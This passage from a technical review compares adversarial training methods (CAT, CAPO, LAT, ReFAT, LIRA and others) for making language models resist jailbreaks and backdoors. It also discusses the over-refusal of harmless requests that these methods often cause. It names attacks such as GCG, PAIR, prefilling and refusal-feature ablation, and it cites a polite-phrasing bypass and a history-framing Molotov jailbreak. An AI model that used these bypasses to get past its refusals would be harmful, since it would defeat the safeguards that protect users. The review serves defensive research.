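The model at 50 updates is the text equivalent of an image classifier that gives every picture the same label. It lost robustness as it became useful again, and replayed strings hid most of that loss. The 61.3% is hard to reconcile with HarmBench's 5.9%. Lan and colleagues used one random seed and trained only LoRA adapters (small add-on matrices), so the implementation may matter a good deal.

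Removing three directions from the finished model's activations at one layer cut the success rate of the replayed strings from 25.0% to zero, but it raised refusals of harmless requests from 22.8% to 96.8%. Robustness and over-refusal both increased, as one would expect if the model had become more likely to refuse in general. Lower sensitivity to the attack string would not by itself make the model refuse harmless requests.

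In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied how training on adversarial text changes with model size. They worked mainly with classifiers, for tasks such as spotting spam, because a classifier's answer is plainly right or wrong. Their adversarially trained models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round they attacked 200 more training texts with GCG, added the attacked versions to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data.

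Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5% for every model size. Accuracy on unattacked text usually held steady or improved, as it had with BERT. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more computation in total. At every size, when the defender doubled the computation used for training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate by using less than twice as much computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could shift to defenders if the trend continues.

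The most informative result for smoothness comes from moving the attack string, which was always at the end of the text during training. When the researchers inserted it 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or not at all. When they put it at the start, no model of any size resisted reliably, although they ran this demanding test with only one random seed. These classifiers seem to have learned something about strings near the end of the text, since a model that had become less sensitive to inserted tokens in general should have resisted in all three positions.

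### How CAT and CAPO work

Computing GCG attacks dominates the cost of R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues kept most of its design but replaced the search over text with a search over embeddings. Their continuous adversarial training algorithm, CAT, works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request, the harmful answer an attacker would want, and the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Perturb the token embeddings over ten gradient steps, each of which makes the harmful answer more probable, and keep every embedding inside its own ℓ2 ball of radius ε.
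3. On the perturbed embeddings, compute a toward loss for the refusal and an away loss for the harmful answer, each with a weight of 0.5.
4. Compute the utility loss, with a weight of 1, on unperturbed everyday conversations. The training data contains seven of these for each harmful request.
5. Update the LoRA adapters on the weighted sum.

The radius is 0.05 times the average embedding length for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and 0.075 times for Zephyr-7B, another chat model built on Mistral. For Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), the main text gives 0.1 but the list of settings gives 0.3.

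CAT's away loss is the logarithm of the harmful answer's probability, which falls without limit as the probability shrinks. R2D2's version is already close to zero when the probability is 1%. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's version and could not get a model that was both robust and useful. With their own unbounded loss, CAT's, the away loss dominated early runs and the models stopped answering harmless requests. They added cut-offs, beyond which further progress on the toward or away loss has almost no effect on training.

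A second algorithm, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), does without the everyday conversations. It adapts a method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and minimises

(h − 1/(2β))², with h = log [p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

where y is the refusal, ŷ the harmful answer, p the model in training and p₀ the original model, which sees the request without the perturbation δ. With β = 0.25, h has a target of 2. The odds of refusal over the harmful answer, under attack, should then be e² or about 7.4 times what they were in the original model without an attack. Overshooting the target raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

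A wider margin can meet this target without smoothing. Suppose an attack lowers the log-odds of refusal by 10. Training could bring h to 2 and the loss to zero by removing that drop and raising the starting log-odds by 2, or by leaving the drop at 10 and raising the starting log-odds by 12.

### What the training cost and achieved

Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million forward and backward passes for R2D2 and 552,960 for CAPO, which gives their headline ratio of 299. CAT needed only 234,000 passes, which would make the ratio about 708. Their R2D2 count assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked requests each, based on its public code, but HarmBench reports 500 updates with 8 requests each. With HarmBench's settings, the attacks take about 10.3 million passes, roughly 19 times CAPO's total and 44 times CAT's. R2D2 took 128 GPU-hours and CAT about 0.7 (780 updates at 3.2 seconds each), a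 ratio near 185. R2D2 needs more computation on all of these measures, but the ratio ranges from about 19 to 708.

They tested robustness against the attacks GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. To test for over-refusal, they wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of HarmBench's harmful ones.

| Model | Training | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
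|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
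| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The paper's table labels the second Zephyr row "CAPO", though the text and settings suggest it is CAT. The figure for PAIR against R2D2 is 60% in the table but 40% in the text.

Training with perturbed embeddings protected every model against GCG, an attack that works on text. Protection against PAIR was less consistent, with no change on Phi-3-mini under CAT and little change on Mistral. In a separate test, an adaptive attack that worked on every request to the original Phi-3-mini never succeeded after either kind of training.

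Adversarial training made the language models less useful, just as it made image classifiers less accurate. Scores fell by 0.2 to 3.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 0.2 to 1.8 points on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten. Standard benchmarks can also miss over-refusal. Researchers usually run MMLU, for example, without the chat template, the fixed text that marks a model's input as a conversation with a user. With the template on, Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 questions after training with CAT and 308 after training with R2D2, while the original model refused none.

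The R2D2 model's refusals depended on the grammar of the request. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the user began with "Could you please", and it also answered requests about bomb-making when they were phrased politely. HarmBench's requests are mostly commands, and the model had learned to refuse commands. When Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased harmful requests politely, 12.5% of them succeeded against the R2D2 model, compared with none against Zephyr after CAT and 15% against Mistral after CAT.

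#### Controls, one-step training and the choice of radius

To test whether the refusal data alone explains the gain in robustness, Xhonneux and colleagues trained with the same preference loss but no attack. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request each way. The perturbations are therefore essential, but the control does not establish that they work by making the model smoother. Training without an attack does not encourage a wide margin either, because raising the log-odds by 2 is enough to meet CAPO's target. Training without attacks but towards a much larger target, by lowering β, would better separate the effect of a wider margin from that of smoothness.

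Xhonneux and colleagues also cut the attack in training from ten steps to one full-length step. On Gemma this lowered GCG's success rate from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% for the ten-step version, while the MMLU score fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. Image classifiers developed gradient masking under one-step training, and GCG is poor at detecting masking because it relies on gradients. It was the only attack they tried on the one-step model. They have better evidence for their main models, which they also tested with PAIR, an attack that uses no gradients, and with an embedding attack of unlimited size. The embedding attack broke every model, so the gradients were still of some use. Neither attack tests the gradients inside the perturbation ball used in training.

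Seven Gemma models trained with different values of ε and β showed a clear trade-off between robustness and usefulness. At one extreme, GCG could barely lower its loss, but the model scored zero on MMLU. At the other, the model scored about 0.39, like the original, but GCG succeeded easily. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of ε. According to the main text, a larger radius gives more robustness and less usefulness, but an appendix describes the reverse as ε grows from 0.0125 to 0.1. The main text is much more plausible, since a larger ball contains every attack in a smaller one, but the paper doesn't resolve the inconsistency.

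#### How far forty prompts can go

All the attack rates in the table come from the first 40 requests in HarmBench's test set, so each request is worth 2.5 percentage points. A rate of 5% means two successes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 17%. Even zero successes are compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. The fall from 70% to 5% on Gemma is far too large to be due to chance. But CAT and CAPO on the same model differ by two successes against seven, a gap that would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the methods were equally good. The difference between one-step and ten-step training, three successes against seven, could also be due to chance.

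Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, tested CAT again, also on 40 HarmBench requests, using both published models and copies that they trained with the public code. GCG succeeded on 15% to 22.5% of requests to Zephyr and 32.5% to Mistral, well above the original 5% and 17.5% but still far below the rates without any defence. On Llama-2-7B, CAT had no visible effect. GCG succeeded on 30% of requests to the published model and 32.5% to the retrained one, compared with 32.5% for the undefended model. The first team had found two successes against the published Llama-2-7B model, and this test found twelve. Sampling error alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 150 times, so different requests or attack settings could also have contributed.

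### Giving hard requests more weight

The main purpose of Zhang and colleagues was to improve CAT and CAPO. Both algorithms average the loss over attacked requests, so a few requests that still fail badly can disappear among many easy ones. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average of the losses L with

τ · log(average of exp(L/τ))

plus a term that helps determine τ. This gives each request a weight proportional to exp(L/τ). With two requests whose losses are 1 and 3, a τ of 10 gives them weights of 45% and 55%, which is nearly an ordinary average. A τ of 1 gives 12% and 88%. WARDEN either learns τ during training or recomputes it for every batch from a limit on how unequal the weights may become. The attack and its radius stay as they were.

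On Mistral, recomputing τ cut the average attack success rate against the CAPO model from 44.1% to 20.6% across plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The model still answered 95% of harmless requests. Holding τ fixed at one setting gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than no reweighting. GCG's success rate against CAT models fell from 32.5% to 17.5% on Mistral and from 32.5% to 20% on Llama-2-7B.

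Some of the other gains look like over-refusal. On Zephyr, CAPO's average attack success fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. A version of WARDEN brought the average to zero on Llama-3-8B with CAT, but the model answered only 65% of harmless requests. On Mistral, at least, models trained within the same ε-ball differed twofold in robustness, so ε alone is a poor predictor of how well a model will resist text attacks. The choice of requests that training concentrates on also matters, somewhat as varied data did for image classifiers.

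### A ball with no other token in it

Zhu and colleagues called an attacker who perturbs embeddings "strictly stronger" than one who changes text, because perturbed embeddings can reach points that match no token. That is true only if the ball of allowed perturbations also contains the points that do match tokens, and CAT's ball almost certainly does not.

In training, CAT lets each embedding move by 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding length. If two tokens have embeddings of average length at right angles to each other, the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41, times that length. An attack therefore covers at most a fourteenth of the distance from one token to the other.

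Real embeddings are less regular than this, and Xhonneux and colleagues do not report distances between their models' tokens, so this is a geometric estimate. It has a wide margin for error, however. The squared distance between two embeddings of length 1 is 2(1 − c), where c is the cosine of the angle between them, so even at a cosine of 0.5 they are a distance of 1 apart. To be within 0.1 of each other, they would need a cosine of at least 0.995, or an angle under 6 degrees. At the radius of 0.3 listed for Gemma and Phi-3-mini, the cosine would have to be at least 0.955. Tokens with unusually short embeddings could also fall within the radius of each other, because the radius depends on the average length. Some near-duplicates may be this close, but hardly the thousands of substitutions that GCG considers.

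CAT perturbs every token at once, so the total size of the change grows with the square root of the number of tokens. At a radius of 0.1, it takes 200 tokens to match the size of a single token swap. That change is spread over the whole prompt, though, and the swap itself remains outside the permitted set. An appended string is even further outside that set because CAT never adds tokens.

For image classifiers, the test attack normally comes from the same perturbation ball as the training attack, so a flatter loss inside the ball is directly relevant to robustness against it. With CAT, every GCG string lies outside the training ball, and a local Lipschitz constant that holds up to a distance of 0.1 gives no guarantee at 1.41. GCG's success rate on Gemma still fell from 70% to 5% with CAT.

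Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, as evidence that the two kinds of robustness go together. The p-value implies that they used four data points, because with four points the p-value of a correlation r is exactly 1 − r, and 1 − 0.9925 = 0.0075. Five points would have given about 0.001, and three about 0.1. With four points, the standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.68 to nearly 1. All the points are versions of one model, Gemma trained with CAPO, from a sweep that included versions with no measurable usefulness. A model that no longer answers anything resists both attacks, and one or two such models would be enough to produce a high correlation.

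If the protection is real, either the model's lower sensitivity extends well beyond the small ball used in training, or training has widened the margin, moving harmful requests so far into refusal that a token swap can no longer undo it. A wider margin would be expected to cause over-refusal, and Phi-3-mini does refuse a third of harmless requests after CAT. But Gemma after CAT answered all 40 harmless requests and still blocked most GCG attacks, so if its margin widened, it widened selectively around harmful requests. Attack success rates cannot distinguish a wider margin from lower sensitivity. Fu and Wang's theory is one attempt to explain how training in so small a ball could produce either.

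## Experiments that train language models against perturbed internal activations

CAT perturbs a model's input embeddings by amounts too small to reach another token's embedding. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations deeper in the network, where researchers hope a small change can have the same effect as a very different prompt.

### How latent adversarial training works

The network is split at a chosen layer into a lower part f and an upper part g. PGD searches the ball around the activations f(x) for the perturbation δ that makes the output g(f(x) + δ) as bad as possible. Training then updates the weights so that the output is right despite δ. Casper and colleagues also clip every perturbed activation to the range that occurs in the current batch, which keeps the attack away from values the network never produces.

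If a direction in the later layers represents a concept such as "this request is harmful", a small perturbation along it can have the same effect as many jailbreaks that nobody has thought of yet. Casper and colleagues consider it an advantage that many perturbed states correspond to no possible text, because a search not limited to real inputs may find failures that developers would otherwise miss.

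The main objection to this freedom is that the model may be trained on states that no prompt can produce. Nobody has shown that the ball contains the states that jailbreaks produce, and Casper and colleagues concede that its radius, ε, is hard to choose in a principled way. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the same ℓ2 radius, 6.0, at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24, although activations at different depths can differ greatly in scale.

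LAT is also less closely tied to smoothness than input training is. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the constant of f times the constant of g. The attack perturbs the output of f, so LAT directly penalises only the sensitivity of g. Training could therefore satisfy the objective by rescaling. If f doubles its activations and g halves the weights applied to them, the network's response to text is unchanged, but a δ of fixed size acts like one half as large. Setting ε as a fixed share of the activations' size, as Casper and colleagues did when they compared layers, prevents this.

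### One method on images and text

Casper and colleagues compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training on image classification, text classification and text generation. They first implanted eight backdoors (also called trojans) in each model, which are hidden rules that make it misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. They then trained the model further on clean data while perturbing either the input (pixels or token embeddings) or a hidden layer. As a control, they also trained with random perturbations of the hidden layer, the same size as LAT's.

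The researchers ran each method with several values of ε. They measured robustness and clean performance as changes from the start of this further training, plotted one against the other, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. The percentages in the table are LAT's extra improvement in the area under this trade-off curve, relative to ordinary adversarial training.

| Task and model | Layer perturbed | New attacks or held-out harmful text | Backdoors |
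|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | after the last residual block | LAT better by 68% | LAT better by 68% (patch triggers) and 1.5% (natural features) |
| Text classification, DeBERTa-v3-large | 3 of 24 | LAT better by 1.1% | LAT better by 1.0% |
| Text generation, Llama-2-7B-chat, Anthropic-HH data | 4 of 32 | no clear difference | LAT better |
| Text generation, Llama-2-7B-chat, BeaverTails data | 4 of 32 | LAT better | ordinary adversarial training better |

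On ImageNet, latent adversarial training (LAT) produced the checkpoint most robust to 18 kinds of attack not used in training, at every level of clean accuracy. Adversarial training on pixels made most checkpoints less robust to these attacks, although an earlier team had found that it could help against the same set. Even for images, then, robustness to bounded pixel perturbations does not guarantee robustness to other attacks.

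The text classifier had to flag descriptions of people being injured, and the new attacks were examples that humans wrote to fool such classifiers. Latent adversarial training (LAT) did best where clean and robust performance were most evenly balanced. At other points on the trade-off curve between the two, embedding perturbations or random perturbations sometimes did as well as LAT or better.

For text generation, Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2 on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, then on desirable text alone, to see how much of the undesirable text it would forget. With the Anthropic-HH data, performance on the two kinds of text rose and fell together, so no method stood out. With BeaverTails, LAT made the model worse at harmful text for a given performance on harmless text. The backdoor results reversed between the two datasets even though the eight triggers were the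 same, and in some configurations all three methods strengthened the backdoors. They did not test jailbreaks.

LAT's advantage was large and mostly consistent on images, but small or dependent on the dataset in language. The 68% and the 1.1% are hard to compare because the image curves use accuracy and the text curves use a measure that balances false alarms against misses. The perturbed layers are more informative. On images, LAT perturbed the output of a ResNet-50's last residual block, which is followed only by an averaging step and one linear layer. For a linear layer, the worst perturbation lowers the gap between two class scores by an amount that depends only on ε and the weights. Training against it requires a wider gap but doesn't directly limit how fast the features change with the pixels. In the language models, most of the network lies above the perturbed layer, so LAT had far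 more opportunity to smooth it, yet the benefit was smaller. Greater smoothness therefore probably doesn't explain LAT's success on images.

Later work also found that late layers are a poor place to intervene in language models. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small correction to a text classifier's activations and found that GCG succeeded much more often when the correction came near the end of the network. They suggest that by then the perturbation has passed through many layers and is harder to remove. Correcting only the last token's activations also failed, because attention carries perturbations in from earlier tokens. Extending the correction to the last 20 tokens reduced GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%.

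He and colleagues also compared training against attacks at each of the three places, using the single task of judging whether film reviews are positive. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded against 2% of texts after LAT, 8% after CAT and 58% after R2D2. On the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, the figures were 10%, 35% and 35%. The difference between LAT and CAT isn't due to the perturbed layer alone, because LAT updated all of the model's weights and CAT updated fewer than 1% of them. LAT also had slightly lower clean accuracy, at 95% compared with 97% to 98% for CAT.

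### Perturbations aimed at a harmful answer

Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which only try to make the right answer less likely. Such an attack succeeds if the model produces gibberish. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the attack at a specific harmful answer instead. Write p(·) for the probability of an answer under the perturbation δ, y for a refusal and ŷ for the harmful answer. The attack minimises

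−log p(ŷ) − log(1 − p(y))

and training minimises the same expression with y and ŷ exchanged, plus a term that preserves behaviour on harmless conversations. The attack perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each within its own ℓ2 ball, and only at the positions of the prompt. In the jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues combined these perturbations with embedding perturbations of the kind that CAT uses.

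The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs. Refusal training uses the same kind of loss without perturbation. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. AutoPrompt is an older attack related to GCG. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants.

| Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
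|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

In the Llama-3 experiment, robustness improved against every attack that still worked after refusal training, but the MMLU score fell by 2.6 points. The experiment didn't test embedding perturbations alone, so it doesn't show how much the latent ones contributed. The Llama-2-7B experiment did test them alone, and they cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%. Adding latent perturbations gave the best average robustness of any method tested, though embedding perturbations had left little room for improvement. The share of harmless requests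 answered rose from 94.4% to 96.2%, while the MT-Bench score, here on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.622 to 0.586. The combined method used about 36 times fewer GPU-hours than R2D2.

The absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge. Under HarmBench's judge, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, although the methods compared similarly. The researchers also found a manual jailbreak for the trained Llama-3, in which the user claims to be studying twentieth-century history and asks how people made Molotov cocktails.

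When Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the Llama-3 training with untargeted perturbations, general performance suffered less than with targeted ones. Robustness was similar or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference in robustness on the same model. PAIR succeeded on 39.0% of HarmBench requests after untargeted LAT and 11.3% after targeted LAT. An adaptive attack that combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens succeeded on 85.5% and 12.9%, respectively.

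After targeted LAT, however, the model refused 44.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 37.2% after untargeted LAT and 10.0% originally. The protection also varied between sets of harmful requests. On AdvBench, another such set, the adaptive attack succeeded against the same model 67% of the time. If the model had become less sensitive to the attack's template in general, it should have resisted the attack on both sets.

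#### Backdoors and unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors from five chat models without knowing the triggers. Standard training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers mostly failed. For one trigger, it raised the safety score that a reward model gave the answers from −12.9 to −8.7, while training with latent perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 raised it to 2.7. Training with perturbations worked on all five models, and with one exception it lowered MMLU scores by less than a point. Untargeted LAT had earlier produced mixed results on backdoors in Llama-2. A plausible reason for the improvement is that the perturbations were now chosen to elicit the kind of answer the backdoor was meant to produce, though the models and data also differed.

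In further experiments, they used LAT to help models unlearn hazardous knowledge. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 62.5% of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology correctly. A standard unlearning method lowered this to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Across the biology and cybersecurity tests, retraining on the same two examples up to 20 times recovered 74.7% of the lost accuracy without LAT and 59.9% with it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it evidently remained in the weights.

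### Removing the refusal feature

A round ball limits perturbations equally in all directions, although activations vary much more along some directions than others. Sheshadri and colleagues stretched the ball to match this variation when they trained Llama-2 to forget the Harry Potter books. The model forgot less of the books than with a round ball but kept more of its general ability. Other researchers perturb activations only along a single direction with a known role.

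Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, use the refusal feature, which earlier work had linked to a model's decision to refuse. They average a layer's activations at the last token of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract. The result is a vector r, with unit direction r̂. To ablate the feature, they replace an activation h with

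h − r̂(r̂ᵀh) + m

where m is the average component along r̂ for harmless prompts. If r̂ is the first axis, h = (5, 2) and m = (1, 0), the new activation is (1, 2). The request then looks harmless along this axis and unchanged along the other. The size of the change depends on the request, so there is no ε to choose.

Yu and colleagues found evidence that jailbreaks work in a similar way. Successful attacks with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates all shifted activations in roughly the opposite direction to r, and most of these attacks stopped working when the researchers restored the feature to its usual value for harmful prompts.

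They also argue that ablation approximates the worst-case perturbation, because refusal features from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all of 99 random directions of the same length. This is a weak test, because a direction can beat all 99 and still be far from the worst. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the closest of 99 random directions to any given direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with it. If the response is roughly linear, the most damaging of the 99 would have only about 4% of the worst possible effect.

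Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) ablates the refusal feature r on a share of the harmful training requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. It recomputes r every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, since the activations change during training. The method needs no gradient search. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, averaged over three automated judges, and the number of forward and backward passes per training step.

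| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal feature ablated | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 11 / 11 |
| Targeted LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

The LAT model is the one Sheshadri and colleagues published, so its training data differ from the other models'. It remained almost as vulnerable to ablation as a model with refusal training alone. This fits *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas and Petrova, 2025), which found that LAT concentrates the representation of refusal. Against text attacks, ReFAT did about as well as the methods that search a whole ball. On Mistral-7B it did better against PAIR, which succeeded on 21.8% of requests after ReFAT and 45.7% after CAT.

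Protection against ablation of the refusal feature does not require smoothness. Suppose a model refuses when 3a + 4b exceeds 5, where a is the refusal feature and b is some other sign of harm. A harmful request with a = b = 1 scores 7, and ablating a lowers the score to 4, so the attack works. If training raises the weight on b to 6, the score under ablation is 6 and the model still refuses. But the Lipschitz constant of the score rises from √(3² + 4²) = 5 to √(3² + 6²) ≈ 6.7. ReFAT trains a model to use other signs of harm when the refusal feature is ablated, which can make the model more sensitive overall. Yu and colleagues did not measure sensitivity, so their results don't show whether this happened.

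ReFAT's failures also point to a dependence on particular features. GCG still broke the trained Llama-3 with strings that made it answer in Italian or slangy English. The harmless prompts used to compute r were in ordinary English, and Yu and colleagues suggest using more varied language.

Yi and colleagues' method, LATPC, removes only part of the refusal feature. For each coordinate, it measures how much the difference between harmful and harmless requests varies from pair to pair, and perturbs only the coordinates where it varies least. When the model is in use, a separate calibration step looks for harmless requests that sound dangerous and shifts their activations towards those of ordinary harmless requests.

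On Llama-3, the adaptive attack succeeded on 91.8% of HarmBench requests against the original model, 88.1% after ReFAT and 13.8% with LATPC. Most of LATPC's improvement came from its calibration step, since the rate was 67.9% without it. This is odd, because calibration is supposed to make the model refuse less. On Mistral, calibration raised the rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. The gain on Llama-3 also didn't carry over well to AdvBench, where the attack still succeeded 63% of the time against the calibrated model.

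Without calibration, LATPC made Llama-3 refuse 52.3% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Mistral 83.1%. Calibration lowered these figures to 36.2% and 45.0%, though another table in the paper gives 26.2% for Llama-3. Yi and colleagues found that such requests clustered with ordinary harmless ones before training but lay between the harmless and harmful groups afterwards. One would expect this shift if training had made the model more inclined to refuse anything suspicious, and it is hard to explain by lower sensitivity alone.

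### Aligning how a model represents instructions

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, object to the geometric assumptions behind targeted LAT, in particular the assumption that an ℓp ball covers the states that matter. Their method, LIRA, uses pairs of instructions. When the goal is to block jailbreaks, the first instruction is a harmful request that the model refuses, and the second is the same request with a safety bypass that the defender has installed. Training makes the model respond to the second as the original model responded to the first. LIRA also blocks the gradients that come directly from the response positions, so the model has to change how it represents the instruction.

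An adversarial version, AdLIRA, alternates between training two groups of layers. It trains the middle third of the network to represent the disguised and plain requests similarly. Then it trains the first third to produce new representations of the disguised requests that bring the harmful answers back, and trains the middle third against those. Because the attack changes weights instead of adding a vector, it is limited by a penalty on changed behaviour for benign instructions rather than by a radius.

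On Gemma 2 9B, Easley and Farquhar tested an attack called PEZ, which searches over embeddings but rounds them to real tokens. It succeeded on 57.1% of requests to the original model, 19.0% after LIRA and 1.5% after AdLIRA. The AdLIRA model refused no benign requests. In a backdoor test where the trigger was a date, AdLIRA cut the share of insecure code by 73.0%, compared with 4.9% for LIRA, so the internal attack accounted for most of the reduction. They did not run targeted LAT as a baseline, so their criticism of the ball remains untested.

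LIRA resembles a smoothness penalty more than ReFAT does, because it trains the model to give nearly the same output for two different inputs. But it chooses those inputs by meaning, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change between any two inputs, in proportion to the distance between them. A model can therefore learn to ignore certain disguises and still react sharply to other changes. When the attacker could set the embeddings freely, attacks still succeeded on 49.2% of requests to Gemma after AdLIRA, down from 95.3%, and on 28.1% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, down from 93.8%.

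## Direct measurements of sensitivity in language models

Researchers cannot use attack success rates to distinguish a wider margin from lower sensitivity, so they need to examine the trained functions. A few teams have done this by differentiating an output, counting how many activations an attacker needs, or perturbing the weights. They measured different quantities, mostly on models that had not been adversarially trained.

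### Local Lipschitzness after safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse harmful requests, normally without using perturbations. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied how this training changes a model's sensitivity, using an artificial language in which the researchers controlled which requests were unsafe.

Each prompt in this language has two task tokens, which stand for operations, and 15 to 25 text tokens that the model applies them to. Whether an operation is safe depends on the text, much as the safety of a request to "design" something depends on whether the next word is "cycle" or "bomb". The researchers trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters to carry out the operations. They then used safety fine-tuning to make it answer unsafe combinations with a "null" token, the equivalent of a refusal.

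For each prompt x they computed

Lip(x) = ‖∇ₓ z(x)‖₂

where z is the highest score that the model gives any token at the point where its answer begins. They call this the local Lipschitzness, although it is only a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. After safety fine-tuning, it was lower on unsafe prompts and higher on safe ones. The drop was larger for direct preference optimisation (DPO) and unlearning, which also train against the unwanted answer, than for training on correct answers alone. Jain and colleagues present the results as histograms, which makes the size of the drop hard to compare with that in image classifiers.

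They attribute this to the model learning to give nearly the same answer to every unsafe prompt, so its output should vary little there. A model can therefore become less sensitive around harmful requests without any adversarial training. If the gradient fell after CAT or LAT, the refusal data alone could be the cause.

The highest score is also an imperfect proxy for the model's decision. Suppose the score of the refusal token has gradient (2, 0). If the score of the best harmful token has the same gradient, a small change leaves the gap between the two scores the same. If its gradient is (−2, 0), the gap changes at a rate of 4, even though Lip(x) is 2 in both cases.

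Lower sensitivity was associated with better resistance to only one of three kinds of jailbreak. When a prompt combined a safe operation with an unsafe one, the model followed the instructions with 88.1% accuracy after training on correct answers alone, 31.5% after DPO and 27.1% after unlearning. Of the other two kinds, one mixed safe and unsafe text and the other used task tokens absent from safety fine-tuning. Accuracy on both was between 96% and 100% after every method. These figures are for the higher of two learning rates, but the pattern was similar at the lower one.

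### How jailbreaks come to resemble safe prompts

Jain and colleagues traced the safety behaviour to small changes in the weights. Each transformer block multiplies activations by a weight matrix W, which safety fine-tuning changes to W + ΔW. In the last two blocks of their small model, ΔW strongly affected the activations of unsafe prompts and had almost no effect on those of safe prompts. The output of ΔW was also nearly orthogonal to anything the original W could produce. The activations of unsafe prompts therefore gained a component that those of safe prompts lacked, and the two sets of activations formed separate clusters in the later layers.

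A two-dimensional example shows the weakness of this arrangement. Let a prompt's activations be (a, b), where b is large only for unsafe prompts. Suppose the original matrix produces (a, 0) and ΔW adds (0, 3b). A safe prompt with activations (1, 0) ends at (1, 0), and an unsafe one with activations (1, 1) ends at (1, 3). A jailbreak that makes the same request but lowers b to 0.1 ends at (1, 0.3), close to the safe prompt, and the model complies.

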